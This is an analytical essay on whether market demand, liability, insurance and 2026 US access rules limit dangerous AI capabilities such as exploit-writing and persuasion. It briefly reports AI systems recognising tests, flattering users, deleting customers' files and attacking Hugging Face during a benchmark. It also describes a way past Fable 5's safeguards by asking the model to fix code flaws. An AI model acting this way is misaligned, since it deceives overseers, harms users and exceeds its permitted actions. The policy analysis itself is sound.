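The simplest argument that market demand limits risk is that computing power and skilled staff are expensive, so a company that spends them on a capability it can't sell has less left for those it can. By this reasoning, no sensible manager would approve a project to teach a model how to spread a disease.

Market demand does limit risk when a dangerous capability requires training that has no other use. For example, a developer with no customers for persuasion has no reason to build a reward model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built to pick the most persuasive replies. The same is true of any weapons knowledge that a model could get only from data nobody wants for another purpose.

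Market demand does not limit skills that develop as by-products of other capabilities, such as much of Opus 5's skill at writing exploits. Models also got better at breaking codes and recognising tests, although hardly any customers wanted these abilities.

Weak demand probably delays the use of a skill that a model gains as a by-product. Anthropic spent heavily on its attacks on HAWK and AES, and Salvi and colleagues' chatbots pushed sponsored books hard only when instructed to. Defenders of the claim that demand limits risk can therefore reply that such a skill does little harm until somebody pays to elicit it, but an attacker can supply the money and the instructions.

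The claim also depends on who counts as a buyer. Security companies now pay for skill at exploiting software flaws, AI developers want research skill for their own use, and armed forces are customers too. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones. By 2019, after years of promises that the military would never use fully autonomous drones, Pentagon documents were discussing autonomous weapons that people would audit only afterwards.

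### Customers want systems they can control

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, and they think market forces will drive most of this change. They write, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

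Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail early, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the self-driving car industry. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and lost its licence, which was a big part of why it fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and the company had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped to cause these outcomes. That is plausible, but four companies (the fourth is Tesla) make a small sample, and some of the pressure that the argument attributes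 to customers came from regulators who could revoke a licence.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think markets are enough. They point out that American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines all competed by cutting corners on safety, because the consequences fell on others and because buyers and workers could not easily judge the danger. They also count social media as a case where markets failed. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, but researchers still dispute which social harms come from recommendation algorithms. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as calling safety "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions".

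Demand for control works best on faults that hurt the customer. A company will stop paying for an agent that deletes its files, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of users' complaints. These are mostly faults in what a model tends to do, and fixing them leaves its underlying capabilities in place. Criminals also want reliable agents, so work on reliability can improve hacking tools. Demand is less likely to limit persuasion, which looks more like social media than like cars, because the people in the 2026 experiments mostly failed to notice false claims.

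Narayanan and Kapoor treat deliberate misuse as a separate problem. In a phishing attack, a model may read public profiles, pick out likely targets and write a friendly email, and none of these steps looks harmful by itself. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They therefore want the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers and operating systems. Their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. The caution of ordinary buyers therefore does not protect against deliberate misuse.

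Evidence since 2025 is mixed on whether buyers get the control they want. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors urge developers to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. That lag would be surprising if customers could easily get reliability by demanding it. But the lag may explain why most people who use AI at work still give it only part of a task, which is the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

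An organisation may be cautious about adopting AI while its staff use it anyway. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, makes this point in its reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Hospitals had been slow to adopt AI tools for predicting sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A hospital that insists on tested, controllable systems still has little influence over how its doctors use chatbots.

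Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten elite debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Neither result refutes the prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity willingly. But someone who wants to swing an election doesn't need to make voters act against their interests, so much of the danger could remain even if the prediction is true.

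Their current position relies less on the market than their 2025 remark about business sense might suggest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They want a broad set of defences, with more attention to resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) likewise concludes that safety cannot depend on model training alone. It recommends independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems autonomously.

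### Specialised services may be cheaper than agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document or designing a component. One of those jobs would be developing new services. People could have the benefits of very capable AI without building a single general agent that pursues its own goals. If such services are cheaper than a general agent, buyers would choose them for ordinary commercial reasons.

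Carlsmith expected planning systems to be useful, but he listed several reasons why market demand might limit risk. Some tasks, such as classifying proteins, do not seem to require a plan. Specialised workers are often more efficient, as in a factory, and a specialised system may need less understanding of the wider world.

According to Carlsmith, even a chief executive's strategic planning might be divided among several systems. One could propose plans and another could predict their effect on earnings. Others could judge whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical, and break the plan into smaller tasks. No single component would be trying to raise the company's earnings, and people could do some of the steps themselves. But the combined system would still plan, because its designers would have built it to do so.

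Gwern replies that buyers want results and will pay for agents to get them. People who ask for directions, for example, want to arrive somewhere and would rather not drive at all. Gwern also expected that keeping people involved would become steadily more expensive as AI got faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the AI and one for a human check. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes, and the check takes more than nine-tenths of the total time. However fast the AI becomes, the whole job can't get more than ten times faster unless somebody shortens or drops the check.

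Gwern also argues that agents should be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study and which experiments to run should learn more from the same amount of computing. And since an agent can decline to act, it should do at least as well as a system that only gives advice. This last point holds only if the agent has enough experience to learn when acting does not help.

When dangerous capabilities are by-products, the distinction between advice and action may matter less than either side suggests. In a passage Gwern quotes, Holden Karnofsky describes a tool as software that calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then displays the answer. An agent makes the same calculation, which is the difficult part, and then carries out the action. A company that sold only an excellent planning tool would still have developed the planning capability, and someone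 else could connect the tool to software that acts.

The market has mostly developed as Gwern expected. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell general models that work as agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense and users' wishes. OpenAI has also offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. But specialisation lowers risk only if the speciality is harmless, and this model specialises in one of the dangerous skills.

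Restricting AI systems to specialised tasks would work well for limiting biological capabilities, since a coding service does not need virology. It could also limit planning and situational awareness in a system that only translates. It would do little to limit the ability to find software flaws, because even a service that only repaired programs would need that ability. Likewise, a specialised sales service would presumably be good at persuasion.

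Drexler's defenders can point out that many agents are assembled from parts. Coding agents, for example, can divide a job among several copies, and people can inspect the work as it passes between them. Drexler also never claimed that agents were harmless or impossible. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes concerns about agents are important and does not dispute it.

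Carlsmith would have been substantially reassured if planning and strategic awareness had turned out not to be uniquely useful. So far, developers and their customers have behaved as though planning is very useful. Some of that reassurance may remain for routine work, where people still delegate small pieces and direct the rest themselves. Much less remains for software and AI research, where buyers place a large part of the value on long independent work.

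### Every gain has to be paid for

The last claim holds in Epoch AI's contingent world, where every skill needs its own investment, so dangerous skills that nobody funded would fall behind commercial ones.

Several results fit this account. Training models directly to persuade increased their persuasiveness more than a large increase in scale did, and models stayed poor at an obscure board game for a year while they improved at many other tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Models' ability to give practical help in a biology laboratory also depends on feedback that is slow and expensive to collect, so it could remain weak for some time.

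Market demand doesn't explain other results, such as the planning skill that one model gained from mathematics practice. Opus 5's exploits are the hardest to explain this way, since its developer was trying to avoid them.

Defenders of the market-demand argument can answer that less obvious spending explains each gain, such as spending on training Opus 5 to fix memory bugs. This is possible, but it makes the argument much less reassuring. If paying for debugging counts as paying for hacking, then programmers have been funding hacking skill all along, and a lack of money will not hold it back.

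The length of a lag also matters. Suppose the longest hacking task that a model can complete is a quarter as long as its longest programming task. If both lengths double every 4.3 months, hacking reaches today's programming level in less than nine months. A skill that doubles only every 20 months, as Tesla's driving software did, would take more than three years to close the same gap. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking, so a lag there would give defenders only a little time to prepare.

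In a contingent world, outsiders could also pay to develop capabilities that the original developer had declined to fund, so a lack of customers would restrain only that developer. A political campaign, for example, could probably afford to build a reward model for persuasion and use it with a small open model.

### Making the harm reach the seller

A seller needs a reason to remove a dangerous skill that develops as a by-product of something it sells. In the earlier illustration, a firm removed exploit skill only if its share of the cost of the harm exceeded the coding revenue it would lose. Legal liability, insurance, reputation and the need for permission to sell can each raise that share.

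Liability makes a company pay after someone is hurt, if the victim can show where the harm came from. A family with a record of a chatbot's conversations has evidence, and companies that make companion chatbots have settled five wrongful-death cases. But a hospital that loses its records to an attacker may never learn which model wrote the exploit. Liability is therefore likely to affect emotional manipulation by chatbots more than hacking or code-breaking.

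Insurance turns a possible future payment into a yearly premium. An insurer that charges less for safer models gives developers a reason to improve safety before anyone is harmed, and the insurer has its own reason to inspect the models. But a company needs insurance only for losses it would have to pay, so insurance creates this incentive only where liability already exists. Insurers also set premiums largely from past losses, and although they have plenty of experience with data theft, they have no record of an epidemic planned with a model's help.

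Reputational pressure can lead developers to fix faults faster than a court can, but only faults that customers notice and dislike. It helped to reverse ChatGPT's flattery, but it gives developers almost no reason to remove a model's ability to recognise tests, because customers will never see that ability.

Losing permission to sell is a harsher sanction, because the company loses the revenue from every use of the product. In the same illustration, the firm had revenue of 30 and saved 1 by not removing exploit skill. Removal would have been cheaper if leaving the skill in had also carried more than a one-in-thirty chance of losing the whole 30. Cruise's licence exposed it to this kind of loss. In June 2026, the US government applied a similar sanction to an AI developer.

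### The American access rules of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 that month. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the order told officials to design a framework under which developers could consult the government before releasing a very capable model. Developers could also let the government examine the model 30 days before public release, and share it early with selected operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers, and Just Security notes that classified tests of cyber skill determine the threshold. The order creates no "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

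An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Lawfare reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version, and suggests this was partly because nobody had yet written the framework's terms. Just Security objected that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that does not want to take part. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics worried instead that the reviews could turn into gatekeeping that favoured established companies.

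Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that even a voluntary review can delay general sale by more than 30 days, because companies usually give a model to trusted partners before they release it to everyone. The federal government is also a large customer of many of these companies, which gives them a commercial reason not to refuse a review.

On 12 June the government went much further. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says that an export control order that day barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports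 that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. The government did not publish its own account. If Anthropic's is accurate, the dispute arose because fixing flaws in code involves much of the same work as finding flaws to attack. A filter that blocked the request would also have blocked one of the most common things programmers ask for.

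Anthropic lost sales of its two best models until both returned on 1 July. Its customers lost access without notice, although very few can have been using the models to attack anyone. The company described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Businesses also had to think about similar orders in future. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. Meanwhile, attackers could have used any of the other models that Anthropic mentioned.

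Customers had already been putting up with smaller inconveniences for the sake of safety. They accepted Fable 5's broad filters and had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around those filters. Anthropic acknowledged that this data rule hurt its business.

The order was a crude way to penalize harm, because a useful penalty rises with the danger and falls when a company reduces it. Anthropic says that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards and found them substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Anthropic lost the model anyway, while competitors kept selling models with comparable skill. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases by leading developers. The episode did show every developer that it could lose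 a product over cyber skill. It is hard to tell whether this changed anyone's training, since Anthropic had already been trying to limit its models' cyber skill.

Officials then became involved in choosing customers. According to two unnamed people cited in CNBC's July report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, as in Project Glasswing. OpenAI had also restricted GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, but the Center for American Progress called the framework voluntary "in name only".

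By mid-October the Trump administration had still not published the rule behind its de facto licensing of AI models. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to its text, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). Secrecy weakens developers' incentive to remove dangerous skills, because they have trouble working out which ones are worth removing if they cannot see the rule.

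Shortly before these events, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it responds to expected harm instead of harm that has occurred, it restricts people who did not cause the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. The June order seems to fit all three. Kapoor and Narayanan thought each sign increased the justification a government should have to give, and Anthropic made a similar complaint. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process for doing so.

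### Where pricing fails

A company can lose no more than it is worth, however much harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion sells a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million. It would therefore turn down a safeguard costing $1 billion a year, even if the safeguard removed the whole danger. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount the insurer could pay. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the eventual bankruptcy of a careless company would be little consolation if its failure had also brought down civilisation, which is one reason they want to keep power over AI from concentrating in a few firms.

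Pricing also works badly if it applies to only some sellers. In the earlier illustration, removing exploit skill cost 6 in lost revenue and prevented 50 in harm. If nine in ten attackers would switch to a competitor's model, removal prevents only 5 in harm and is no longer worth its cost to society. If every developer removes the skill, removal again prevents the full 50. Narayanan and Kapoor say that races to cut corners ended in other industries once regulation made companies bear the cost. Those industries mostly answered to regulators where they operated, but an attacker can use a model from a country with different rules.

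Charging for risk is even harder with models that anyone can download. Anthropic could switch off two models in an evening, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. It also earns nothing directly from most of them, so there is no sale on which to charge for the risk. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. Kapoor and Narayanan are more doubtful. Control of nuclear weapons was somewhat enforceable because it could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while the main techniques for building AI are well known. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They argue that governments would need lasting power over what companies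 and researchers may publish to maintain that gap.

A developer can also use a model before selling it. Customers had no chance to reject the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened while they were working on a benchmark. The American framework offers the government a look at a model 30 days before public release, but by then the developer may have been using it for months to speed up research. The company could still be liable if someone outside it were harmed. It would not be liable for using an unreleased model to build a more dangerous one, at least until someone was hurt.

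Kapoor and Narayanan would rather reduce the harm itself. They recommend that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders, that more organisations pay people who report software flaws, and that schools, hospitals and power grids get help testing their systems with AI. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw, and they became a core part of defence even though anyone could download them. Such measures protect against stolen and downloaded models as well as those on sale.

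An economic drawback of this approach is that governments and potential victims pay for the protection, rather than the company that sells the model. Reducing the total harm also reduces the damages the seller could be liable for, so the seller has less reason to remove the skill. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little of this work so far. They blame this partly on politics, since better defences need money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, while the executive branch can restrict an AI company by itself.
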